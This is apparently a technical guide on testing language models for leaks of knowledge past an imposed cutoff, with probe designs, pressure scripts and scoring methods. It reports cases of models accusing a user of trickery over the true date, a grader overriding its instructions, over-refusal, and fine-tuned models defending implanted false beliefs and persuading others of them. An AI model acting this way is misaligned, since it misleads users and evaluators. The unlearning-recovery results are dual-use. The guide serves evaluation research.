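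The same answer can be right or wrong depending on how the cutoff treats later information in the prompt. Under one policy, the cutoff limits only what the model may take from memory, so the model can use any later document it is given. This suits a chatbot whose users ask about the news. Under a stricter policy, the model has to ignore later information wherever it comes from. This suits backtesting, where a search may return pages from after the cutoff by mistake.

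| Answer beside an article about Musk's purchase | Later documents allowed | Later documents to be ignored |
|---|---|---|
| "Elon Musk, according to the article." | Correct | Wrong, but not leakage |
| "Its public shareholders." | Over-refusal, because it withholds what the article says | Correct |
| "The article must be fake." | Over-refusal | Wrong, because it doesn't answer the question |
| "Elon Musk, who paid $44 billion." (The article gives no price.) | Leakage | Leakage |

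Repeating the article is never leakage, because the fact came from the prompt. Under the second policy, it is still a failure to follow instructions, and the developer should count it separately from leakage.

The prompt also has to state whether the model may use later information. "Your knowledge ends on 31 December 2021" and "Use only information available by 31 December 2021" are close to equivalent when the model has only its memory to draw on. If the prompt includes a later article, the first instruction seems to allow the model to use it, while the second forbids it. A bank that treats the two as paraphrases would mark some good answers wrong.

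### One question beside four texts

To separate reading from remembering, the developer can ask "Who owns Twitter?" beside four different texts of about the same length.

| Text | Right answer if later documents are allowed | Right answer if the model must ignore them | Answer that suggests memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the fact: Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 | Elon Musk | Its shareholders | None, since "Musk" could come from the text or from memory |
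| States a related fact: Twitter laid off about half its staff in November 2022 (no owner named) | Its shareholders, as far as the model knows | Its shareholders | Elon Musk |
| Alters the fact: Marc Benioff completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 | Marc Benioff, according to the text | Its shareholders | Elon Musk |
| Is irrelevant: a history of lighthouses | Its shareholders | Its shareholders | Elon Musk |

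If the article has been altered to say that Benioff bought Twitter, a model that replies "The article is mistaken, Musk bought Twitter" is leaking later knowledge, because nothing known in 2021 favours Musk over Benioff. It is a leak even though the reply is true and many users would be grateful for it. Doubt alone is weaker evidence, since a careful model might doubt any report of a sale it has never heard of. It suggests memory only if the model doubts the Benioff article more often than an equally plausible one about Musk.

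No single answer shows what the model is doing, but the four together often do. The table assumes that later documents are allowed.

| Fact stated | Related fact | Fact altered | Irrelevant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Shareholders | Benioff | Shareholders | The model uses the text and keeps its memory out |
| Musk | Musk | Benioff | Shareholders | It uses the text, but later news about Twitter also brings back the memory |
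| Musk | Shareholders | Musk | Shareholders | It uses its memory to correct the text |
| Musk | Musk | Musk | Musk | It answers from memory whatever the text says |
| Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders | It doesn't use the text |

Four of the five patterns begin with "Musk". A bank that supplied only articles stating the fact would give all four full marks.

*That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies similar conflicts in code generation, sorts answers into three groups according to whether they match the model's memory, the supplied text or neither. A cutoff probe needs a fourth group for the earlier answer, or "its shareholders" would count as a miscellaneous error.

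The test includes irrelevant text because any text can change how much a model recalls. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier work in which six models disregarded answers they knew in over 60% of cases once the prompt contained other text, relevant or not. Suppose the developer's model leaks on 10% of questions with no text, 6% with irrelevant text and 15% with related text. The related articles seem to add 5 percentage points of leakage compared with no text, but they add 9 compared with irrelevant text of the same length.

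### When the text contradicts the model's memory

Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the false answer 98–99% of the time. That overstates how readily the false sentence overrode correct answers, because the models answered only 46–62% of the questions correctly without it. A probe bank can avoid this by using only events that pass the memorisation check.

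On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also told the five models which source to trust. When told to use only the document, all five followed it almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 still followed the document on 6% of questions, Claude on 8%, Gemini on 12%, Llama 4 Maverick on 51% and DeepSeek V3 on 71%. All five resisted the document better on famous subjects than on obscure ones.

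Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, got a much worse result from a frontier model. They first established which answer each model consistently gave to a question, then showed it a passage that agreed, disagreed plausibly or disagreed absurdly. For a question about what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative was the planet's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party. Told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 kept its answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed, 71.8% when it disagreed absurdly and only 33.7% when it disagreed plausibly.

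Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Sun and colleagues used whole passages instead of one sentence, and their questions came from collections in which more than one answer is defensible, so changing an answer was sometimes reasonable. But real news articles are also long and plausible, so the result from Sun and colleagues is more worrying for a developer who wants a model to ignore later documents.

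Neither study tested exactly what a cutoff requires. "Use your own knowledge" directs a model to its memory, but a model with a 2021 cutoff has to ignore both the article and its own later memory. An instruction that stops it from copying the Benioff article could therefore make it answer "Musk" more often. The facts also differ. A film's director never changes, but Twitter's owner did, and earlier work that Jeripity Venkata cites found that models resist supplied text more when the fact is one that changes over time.

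Conflicts can also cause a grading model to make mistakes. Sun and colleagues describe an answer that faithfully summarised a text recommending motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o was supposed to check only whether the answer matched the key, but it marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grader trained on reports of Musk's purchase could similarly mark "Marc Benioff" wrong, so automatic name matching is a safer way to score the altered-text probes.

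### When the text brings back something it doesn't state

A language model predicts each word from all the text before it. In the training text, news of the Twitter layoffs usually mentioned Musk, so an article about the layoffs in the prompt makes "Musk" a more likely next word, even if the article never names him.

Text that the model writes itself can have the same effect. Asai and colleagues suspect that this is why step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o worse at indirect questions. But on their historical-event questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 67.3% to 85.8% at the cutoff closest to the event.

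The most detailed tests of supplied text come from research on unlearning. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) applied five unlearning methods to hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity in two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then put text before each four-option question to see whether the knowledge came back. Some of this text was ordinary paragraphs from the material to be forgotten, the material to be kept or Wikipedia. The rest was example questions with answers, taken from the test of forgotten knowledge, a set of safe questions on neighbouring topics, or school and college exams. They charted accuracy against the length of the paragraphs and the number of examples, though their discussion concentrates on the examples.

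The table shows percentage accuracy on the hazardous biology questions for two of the methods. ELM trains a model to write about a topic as a novice would, and RMU scrambles the model's internal response to that topic.

| Model | No examples | Examples on forgotten topics | Safe neighbouring examples | School and college examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before unlearning | 65.9 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
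| Zephyr-7B after ELM | 26.6 | 39.7 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.7 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3-8B after ELM | 33.2 | 29.6 | 34.3 | 39.1 |

With ELM, accuracy generally rose as the number of examples grew, then dipped slightly at the highest numbers. With the other four methods, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected by chance or fell to it. Diamant and colleagues describe no comparable recovery in cybersecurity. The two models had less accuracy to recover there, since they had scored only 42–44% before unlearning.

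The ELM result shows that much of Zephyr's knowledge had survived, because school biology exam questions don't contain the answers to hazardous ones. Oddly, the examples furthest from the forgotten topics helped most. This suggests that the examples returned the model to its normal way of answering questions rather than cueing particular facts. Its accuracy on the safe neighbouring questions also rose from 28% to 93% after examples of the same kind.

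The low scores for the other methods are hard to interpret. After RMU, Zephyr's accuracy on the safe questions fell from 47% to 25% when examples came first, so the extra text seems to have stopped it from answering properly. On Llama, two methods scored exactly 24.67% with more than one set of examples, as a model would if it chose the same letter every time. A cutoff bank could likewise record a model that has stopped answering properly as one that doesn't leak. Each supplied text therefore needs a companion question that the model can answer from its pre-cutoff knowledge, such as who founded Twitter.

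A text can also contain clues that let a model answer correctly without relying on memory. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automatic method of writing prompts because it repeatedly added such clues. One prompt included the statement that whooping-cough bacteria escape vaccines through changes in their surface proteins, just before a question whose answer was "antigenic drift". Running a memory-free model on the related texts would catch such clues.

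### Why forgetting is the wrong standard

Diamant and colleagues hold that a model hasn't forgotten a fact if any prompt can recover it. That standard is sensible for hazardous knowledge but isn't necessary for an imposed cutoff. The model is allowed to retain a fact from after the cutoff and, if later documents are allowed, must use it when a document in the prompt states it.

Unlearning often destroys a model's ability to use information supplied in the prompt. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, made two small models forget some invented authors, then asked about those authors with the answer included in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma-2B-IT scored 0.81 after negative preference optimisation and 0.00 after RMU. When asked for an author's full name, which was in the prompt, the RMU model produced nonsense containing the word "demon".

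Peng and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a third goal to the usual two of forgetting some facts and keeping the rest. For each question $q$ about a forgotten fact and text $c$ that states the answer, they penalised the difference

$$\text{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot \mid q,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid q,c)\big),$$

which measures how far the new model's answers with the text in front of it have moved from those of the original model. Scores with the text rose to between 0.95 and 0.99 for all three methods they extended, and the models recalled only slightly more without it.

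Cutoff training could borrow the idea, but the third goal should cover only questions that the text answers. In these experiments, the text nearly always contained the answer. If an article leaves the answer out, the original model may well supply it from memory, and training a new model to match that response would teach it to leak.

### Hints that nobody meant to supply

Later information can also get into a prompt by accident. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Claude.ai, whose standing instructions reportedly said that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's stated training cutoff was November 2024.

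Web search is a much larger source of accidental leaks. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* tested whether a search engine's date filter keeps later information out. The researchers took 393 settled Metaculus questions and had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They set Google to return only pages from before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. They did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. They then had gpt-oss-120b rate every page from 0 (no later information relevant to the question) to 4 (the answer itself).

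| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The last two rows look worse than the second partly because each question had about 100 chances to turn up a bad page. The ratings are fairly reliable. The model agreed with human raters on 76% of 134 pages (counting 0 and 1 as the same), and most of its other ratings were close.

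A few such pages are enough to spoil a backtest. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025 whose outcomes came after its training cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with an average of 74 clean pages. With about five pages rated 3 or 4, it improved to 0.108. The researchers had deliberately picked questions for which an answer was available, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

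The later information got in by four routes, and a developer who collects articles for a probe bank will meet all of them.

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links and sidebars.** An article from 2016 about North Korean missiles carried a link to news of a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong metadata.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
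- **Omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran from 1951 to 2025 and listed no war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

Pages for older cutoffs are more likely to contain later information because they have had longer to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. A 2021 article about Twitter, downloaded today, may well have a footer that links to x.com. The researchers recommend using copies of pages saved at the time. For a bank of a few hundred events, someone can also copy the body of each article without the links, sidebars and comments.

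### Models that reject the true date

A model can also make the opposite mistake and reject later information that is true. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), it kept answering that the year was 2024 even after Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, and it responded that he was trying to trick it. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) reports that a Google search finally changed its answer.

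Sometimes the disbelief appears only in the model's reasoning. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the search results as satire or an alternate reality. *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* (2025), a user's report, describes a stranger case in which the model gave the current date as 3 April 2025 and then objected that a document placed fires from January 2025 in the past.

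These are individual reports about models that Google has since replaced, so they don't show how common the problem is. Some apparent denials also occur because the model has seen no evidence of the event, rather than because it rejects the evidence. In January 2026, ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) found that ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly two days later, and concluded that the first reply came from a failure to search.

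Cutoff training could plausibly make models more likely to deny real events, because it rewards them for answering as if later events were unknown. Giving the model a text that states the later fact tests for this, provided that the scoring checks more than whether the right name appears. "My own knowledge ends in 2021, but this article says Elon Musk bought Twitter" is a good answer when the model is allowed to use later documents. "In this fictional scenario, Elon Musk owns Twitter" contains the same name but presents a true report as fiction, so it should be scored as a denial.

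The date in the system prompt should stay the same across all four texts, because an odd date can cause refusals by itself. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes 25 refusals by a small Llama model, 6 of which mentioned the date or the cutoff, including one that gave 1963 as the cutoff. The refusals nearly disappeared with plausible dates, but a test of an imposed cutoff may need implausible ones.

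## How can leakage be tested in a conversation with pressure?

A model that answers one question correctly may still leak when the user keeps asking. Suppose the developer's model replies that shareholders own Twitter, and the user asks "Are you sure?" If the model then names Elon Musk, that is leakage, because nobody in the conversation had mentioned him.

The same name is much weaker evidence of leakage at other points in the conversation. If the user has already claimed that Musk bought Twitter, the model may just be agreeing, as with a leading question. And a model that named Musk in its first answer will probably name him again in its third, because its earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. Counting the third answer as another leak would count one mistake twice.

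A grader needs to track which facts from after the cutoff have come up and who mentioned them first. Such a fact is new evidence of leakage only if neither the user nor the model has already stated it. The grader needs separate labels for when the model agrees with the user and when it repeats an earlier leak. An answer can combine agreement with a new leak, for example by accepting the user's claim about a product and adding its price.

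### Ordinary forms of pressure

Most users apply pressure without planning to, by asking again, expressing doubt, making a claim of their own or asking for a best guess. A probe bank should stick to these kinds of pressure, since most cutoffs don't have to withstand elaborate tricks.

Each form of pressure gives the model a different amount of information. "Are you sure?" contains no facts, while "That's wrong" rules out an answer. Ruling out an answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the correct one, but if the question is "Who owns Twitter?" and the model is told that "the shareholders" is wrong, a model with no memory of the sale still has little reason to name Musk.

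*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) measured how such follow-ups affect unlearned models. Pan and Wang took versions of Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology and asked them each four-option question twice. In one test, they told the model when its first answer was wrong. In another, they also barred it from choosing that option again. In the third, they asked it to reconsider without saying whether it had been right. The table gives the percentage of right answers, including questions the model got right the first time.

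| Model | First answer | Told "wrong" | Told "wrong", old option barred | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before unlearning | 66.9 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama after gradient ascent | 25.0 | 59.2 | 75.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama after negative preference optimisation | 24.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama after RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr after negative preference optimisation | 24.7 | 54.3 | 69.2 | 25.1 |

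Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that the model becomes worse at predicting the text it should forget.

The scores with the old option barred look worse than they are, because a model that guesses would get 25% right at first and then a third of the remaining 75%, for a total of 50%. Llama's 70.2% after negative preference optimisation is still well above that. Llama corrected 60% of its wrong answers after negative preference optimisation and 37% after RMU, while guessing would have corrected 33%.

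Asking the model to reconsider is the cleaner test, because the user reveals nothing about the answer and chance accuracy stays at 25%. After negative preference optimisation, Llama changed only 26% of its answers when asked to reconsider, but its accuracy rose by 22.9 percentage points. At least 88% of the changes must therefore have corrected a wrong answer, so the knowledge was clearly still in the model. Zephyr, trained with the same method, showed almost no recovery.

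Pan and Wang suggest that the follow-up triggers extra reasoning, but the models could reply only with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning.

A model can also seem to have forgotten because it ignores the user. In the cybersecurity version of the test, Llama unlearned with gradient ascent changed only 8.8% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong, and scored 30.9%. When it could not repeat its earlier answer, it scored 64.2%. Pan and Wang also found that stronger unlearning reduced recovery but made models stop changing their answers. A cutoff bank should therefore apply the same pressure to some questions about events before the cutoff, to check that the model still responds sensibly.

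The general risk also applies to imposed cutoffs, since a follow-up may bring out a fact that the first answer withheld. The percentages can't be carried over, because they come from two small models that couldn't decline to answer. The right response to pressure also differs. An unlearned model that is told "That's wrong" has made a mistake, but a model with a 2021 cutoff is right about Twitter's shareholders and should keep its answer. Switching to "I can't tell you who owns Twitter" would be over-refusal.

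### When a longer conversation is enough

Leakage may rise during a conversation even without pressure. In another experiment, Pan and Wang had a simulated user ask five questions about hazardous biology or sociology, confirming right answers and correcting wrong ones. The questions were either multiple-choice or open. The model then answered a new hazardous biology question.

After negative preference optimisation, Llama's accuracy was 25.3% with no earlier conversation, 31.0% after open questions about biology and 29.4% after open questions about sociology. Most of the rise therefore did not come from discussing biology, though without the sociology comparison a developer could easily have attributed all of it to the subject. The original Llama also improved after the sociology conversation, from 67.3% to 70.5%.

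After the biology conversations, the accuracy of Llama with RMU fell from 27.2% to 24.7%, which Pan and Wang describe as stronger forgetting. But its accuracy on general exam questions also fell, from 55.2% to 23.0%, which is below chance. The model had probably stopped answering properly, as RMU models also did after example questions. Some conversations should therefore end with an easy question about something before the cutoff, to check that the model still answers properly.

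### Fixed scripts and simulated users

The user's side of a conversation can come from a fixed script, which is the same for every model, or from a second language model that responds to each answer. Two studies of models with implanted false beliefs show the difference.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a fixed script. They wanted one model that would treat any claim in a special part of its prompt as something it already knew. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, and tested it on new false claims.

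The script has three messages. The user asks what the model knows about the claim and whether it is accurate, then objects that reliable sources contradict it, and finally reports having checked references that state the opposite. The model passes only if it asserts the claim at the start and still does so after both objections. The script runs eight times for each of 25 claims.

Under pressure, the trained model passed more often than the original model with the same claim in its prompt, but less often than models fine-tuned on one claim each. It did worst on absurd claims and on events after its training cutoff. Without pressure, when questions only required reasoning from the claim, it used the claim nearly as often as the models fine-tuned on one claim, except for events after the cutoff. Testing with ordinary questions alone would therefore have made its beliefs look firmer than they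 were.

However, a single pass mark gives the same result to a model that never accepted the claim and one that accepted it but gave it up at the last message. Scoring every turn would distinguish them.

Slocum and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B with a simulated user, Claude 4 Sonnet, which pointed out contradictions and tried to persuade the model over four turns that its implanted belief was false. Models fine-tuned on false documents mostly held on to their beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of them, although the most absurd beliefs were weaker. Models that were only given the claim in a prompt often gave it up.

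A simulated user is more realistic because it can respond to a weak answer, but two models may then face very different pressure. In one published example, the false claim is that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when they rejected it. Against the fine-tuned model, the simulated user mostly argued that a 52–48 result was too narrow to have such immediate effects. Against the prompted model, it suggested that "the true outcome of the vote was different", which revealed the answer because a vote like this has only two outcomes. Several of the simulated user's messages also break off mid-sentence, which is rare for real users. These are only two conversations, so they don't show how often such problems occur.

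The risk is greater in a cutoff bank, because the simulated user is a language model that was probably trained on text about Musk's purchase. Leaving the later answer out of the simulated user's instructions helps, but the developer also has to search its messages for names and facts it shouldn't have mentioned.

A branching script is a sensible compromise. The developer writes all the user's messages in advance, and a simple rule picks the next one according to whether the model answered, declined or objected. The script adapts partly to the model's replies, is easy to repeat and can't supply an answer the developer didn't plan. Free conversations with a simulated user are still useful for finding weaknesses that the script misses.

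#### What the belief studies suggest about cutoffs

In the belief studies, the model has to maintain a false claim against a user who is right, whereas a model with an imposed cutoff has to maintain an answer that was right in 2021, even though it may have learned about later changes. The closest parallel is the prompted models, which also had to maintain a position that conflicted with what they had learned. They tended to give way, which suggests that a cutoff imposed only by an instruction may weaken under pressure. These studies can't show whether cutoff training holds up better, because their training aimed to change what the model believed, while cutoff training aims to change which facts it uses.

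Results from Slocum and colleagues give another reason not to treat agreement as evidence of memory. They presented false claims to an unedited model as the results of an invented web search, and the model often accepted them even though it had learned otherwise. The same claims had less effect when placed in the model's standing instructions.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

A follow-up question can also reduce leakage. In the *ExAnte* benchmark, Liu and colleagues asked models to check whether their previous answer had relied on information from after the cutoff and to revise it if it had. The table shows the percentage of leaked answers without and with this check. These 2024 figures are mainly of historical interest.

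| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date an event one week after the cutoff | 67.3 → 34.1 | 60.3 → 2.7 | 97.4 → 20.0 |
| Predict a share price | 86.6 → 5.4 | 86.6 → 26.0 | 36.2 → 6.6 |
| List research papers | 82.0 → 80.9 | 66.2 → 40.3 | 78.4 → 38.5 |
| Write facts about a Wikipedia topic | 10.2 → 12.5 | 20.8 → 23.2 | 14.0 → 14.8 |

The check worked well on dates and share prices, where each answer contained a single fact. Some of the improvement on share prices came at a cost, as GPT-4o's average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from 72 to 176. On Wikipedia topics, the check didn't help any of the models. (The starting figures for that task come from prompts with an explicit cutoff instruction, because the basic prompt didn't mention a cutoff.)

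GPT-4o often missed leaks in its lists of research papers. In 294 checks of these lists, it reported no leakage 161 times and leakage only 44 times, although about 80% of the lists contained a leak. The other 89 checks produced no usable response.

A revision could also add leaked information. Under a cutoff at the end of 2011, one model wrote that Facebook had gone public in May 2012, and its revised answer added that the share sale had raised $16 billion. In another example, the model's original statement about Facebook's purchase of Instagram was already a leak, because the purchase took place in April 2012. Liu and colleagues treat that example as a false alarm, in which the model replaced an acceptable statement with a leaked one.

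Leakage also depended on whether the check took place in the same conversation. On share prices, Claude leaked 21.3% of the time after checking its answer in the same conversation and 0.1% when a fresh copy of the model did the checking. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, leaking 1.5% of the time with a check in the same conversation and 19.7% with a fresh copy. Liu and colleagues conclude that separate checks generally work better, but these figures support that only for Claude. Slocum and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with implanted beliefs. Models were sometimes better at spotting a false claim in their own answer if told that another model had written it.

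Developers can test self-checking on current models as a possible remedy for leakage under an imposed cutoff. A self-check shouldn't change the first answer's score, because the user has already read that answer.

### A six-turn script

The script in the table tests for leaked knowledge of the Twitter purchase under the 2021 cutoff. It doesn't mention "Elon Musk" until the fifth turn, because once the script has given the name, the model's use of it no longer shows that the model remembers the buyer.

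| Turn | Form of pressure | User's message | New evidence of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Who owns Twitter? | Naming Musk |
| 2 | Asking again | Are you sure? | Naming Musk |
| 3 | Doubt | That doesn't sound right to me. | Naming Musk |
| 4 | Best guess | Who do you think will own it a year from now? | Naming Musk |
| 5 | A claim | I read that Elon Musk bought it. | Adding a later detail, such as the month |
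| 6 | A question based on the claim | How much did Elon Musk pay for Twitter? | $44 billion |

In the first three turns, the model should keep to its answer that shareholders own the company. In the fourth, it can predict that they will still own it or reply that it can't know. In the fifth, it can reply that it knows of no such purchase. It may also accept the user's claim, but only if the cutoff allows later information from the prompt. Either way, it shouldn't be able to give the price.

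#### Measuring when leakage starts

The turn of first leakage, $T$, is the first turn in which the model states a later fact that nobody has mentioned. The share of conversations still free of leakage after turn $t$ is

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{number of conversations with } T > t}{\text{number of conversations}}.$$

A conversation that never leaks counts as leak-free after every turn. The table gives invented results for 200 conversations, one about each event in the bank.

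| Turn | First leaks | Conversations still free | Share still free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 176 | 88% |
| 3 | 10 | 166 | 83% |
| 4 | 16 | 150 | 75% |
| 5 | 6 | 144 | 72% |
| 6 | 24 | 120 | 60% |

A single question would have found leakage in 10% of conversations, while the whole script finds it in 40%. The developer should also report that 75% of conversations are still free of leakage after turn 4, because the user hasn't mentioned the purchase up to that point.

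The table doesn't show which form of pressure is strongest, because by turn 4 the conversations most likely to leak have already done so and the model has faced two earlier challenges. To compare the forms fairly, the developer can randomize the order of turns 2 to 4 for each event.

Some conversations with a simulated user have to be dropped from the count partway through. Suppose 20 of 200 conversations leak at turn 1, and the simulated user then names Musk in 30 of the other 180. Those 30 can no longer be used to test whether the model would have recalled the name on its own. If 3 of the remaining 150 leak at turn 2, the estimated share of conversations that have not leaked by the end of that turn is $0.90 \times (1 - 3/150) = 88.2\%$. This assumes that the 30 would have leaked at the same rate as the 150, which is doubtful if the simulated user tends to name Musk when the model gives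 evasive answers.

#### Three controls

Like leading questions, the script needs an invented-fact control. The developer runs the same six turns about an invented purchase of Pinterest by Jeff Bezos, with a plausible price chosen in advance, such as $25 billion. The control measures how often the model names Bezos before the user does and how often it guesses the chosen price.

A neutral conversation of about the same length as the pressured one separates the effect of pressure from the effect of length. The user spends five turns on an unrelated subject, such as the history of lighthouses, and then asks how much Musk paid for Twitter.

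The developer also asks that final question alone in a new conversation. Suppose the model gives the right price 12% of the time when asked alone, 15% after the neutral conversation and 27% after the script. Pressure then accounts for about 12 percentage points and length for about 3. The 27% is higher than the 24 first leaks in the table would suggest because it covers all 200 conversations, including those that had leaked earlier.

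A script also gives the model six chances to leak, which raises total leakage even without pressure, just as extra wordings do. Asking the opening question in six separate conversations shows how much leakage comes from repetition alone.

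## How should results be scored, and how often can the bank be used?

Asking about a bank of 200 events in several wordings, formats and conversations produces thousands of answers. The developer has to turn them into a leakage rate with an accurate margin of error, and has to avoid using that rate to adjust the model, because the bank would then no longer be held out.

### Short answers

For "Who owns Twitter?", a program can search each answer for the later owner's name and its variants. The search will also catch harmless replies, such as "I know of no purchase by Musk" after the user has named him, so a person should read the matches. Each answer then goes into one of the five outcome categories, from leaked to over-refused.

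Numerical answers need a tolerance. Liu and colleagues checked how much their 3% tolerance for share prices mattered. Without an explicit ban on later information, GPT-4o's leakage was 43% with a tolerance of 0.1%, 86% with 3% and 94% with 5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's leakage at the same tolerances was 12%, 42% and 52%. Gemini leaked least at every tolerance they tried, so that finding depends much less on the tolerance than the rates do. A developer should fix the tolerance before testing and also report results at a stricter one.

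### Long answers

Scorers must split a long answer into claims that can be checked separately. "Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022, is based in San Francisco" contains two claims, and only the one about Musk's purchase counts as a leak under the 2021 cutoff.

It's best for the developer to report both the share of claims that leak and the share of answers with any leak, because answer length distorts each measure. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of leaking, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing a leak, so counting answers penalises long ones. Padding lowers the share of claims that leak, since adding ten harmless facts to a ten-claim answer halves it.

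For forecasts, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) also weights each claim by how much it affects the prediction. A language model splits the explanation for a forecast into claims and sorts them into nine types. Timeless definitions and stable facts, such as the number of US Supreme Court justices, count as safe without a search. The outcome itself and its consequences always count as leaks. The other five types (conditions at a given time, measurements, comparisons, events and publications) need a date, which is when the public could first have known the claim. A language model judges whether the stated date is plausible, and a web search settles doubtful cases. A vague date counts as the end of its period, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023, which errs towards finding leaks.

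The weights are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The researchers rerun the model with different subsets of the claims and estimate how much each claim changes the forecast on average, over all the orders in which the claims could be added. Simply removing one claim at a time wouldn't work. In one court case, all five claims revealed the ruling, so the other four would have given it away whichever one was missing. The Shapley method gave each a fifth of the credit. If $\phi_i$ is the weight of claim $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, the score is

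$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

One question, with a cutoff of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Four of the seven claims in Qwen3.5-35B's explanation drew on a settlement from 29 September. These four made up 57% of the claims but 46% of the weight. The model had dated three of them to late August, and the date check corrected this. However, the system filed Musk's tweet and two other August events as timeless definitions, which skip the date check. These events came before the cutoff, but a later event misfiled in the same way would pass as safe.

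The table shows weighted leakage in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for 1,942 questions whose outcomes the models could have learned in training, and the second is for 827 questions settled after their training cutoffs.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 5.2 / 0.6 | 2.7 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 0.2 |
| Instruction and claim checks | 1.6 / 0.5 | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
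| Instruction and date-filtered search | 13.1 / 16.7 | 8.9 / 17.0 | 4.7 / 18.5 |
| Instruction, search and claim checks | 1.8 / 3.7 | 1.0 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 4.2 |

Without search, the models can't leak on the second group, so the 0.2–0.6% is roughly the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to invented claims that happen to have late dates. With search, later pages got past the date filter and caused much more leakage than memory did.

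The low figures for claim checks are less convincing because the system that removes leaked claims uses the same instructions as the system that scores the remaining claims. The second system will probably miss any leak that the first misses. The paper reports no comparison with human labels, so the share of leaks that both miss is unknown. The score also covers only what the explanation states, and *Simulated Ignorance Fails* suggests that later knowledge can improve a forecast even when the explanation never mentions it.

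Weighting leaked claims by their effect on the conclusion makes sense when the forecast matters most. In an ordinary summary of Twitter's business, every leaked claim should count equally, because the user reads all of them.

### A second score for usefulness

A model that refuses every question never leaks, so the developer also needs to score how often the model gives a good answer to questions about events before the cutoff and to probes with an earlier answer. Suppose one model leaks on 4% of probes and answers 90% of the pre-cutoff questions correctly, while another leaks on 1% and answers 55%. The first is probably the better chatbot and the second may be safer for backtesting, but a combined score would hide this tradeoff.

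Answers must be scored against what people knew at the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B rank five healthcare shares by their expected returns over the six months from 1 December 2019. With only a cutoff instruction, its ranking matched the actual returns exactly, but 56% of the weight behind it came from leaked claims, including that Moderna was working on a Covid vaccine. With search and claim checks, no leaks remained, and the model put Dexcom fourth instead of second. The forecast without leaks therefore scores worse against the actual returns.

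### Correcting an automatic judge

There are often too many answers for people to read, so developers have a language model judge which ones leak. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real leaks it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean answers it passes. To estimate both, people label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include answers the judge passed, because any leaks it missed are among them.

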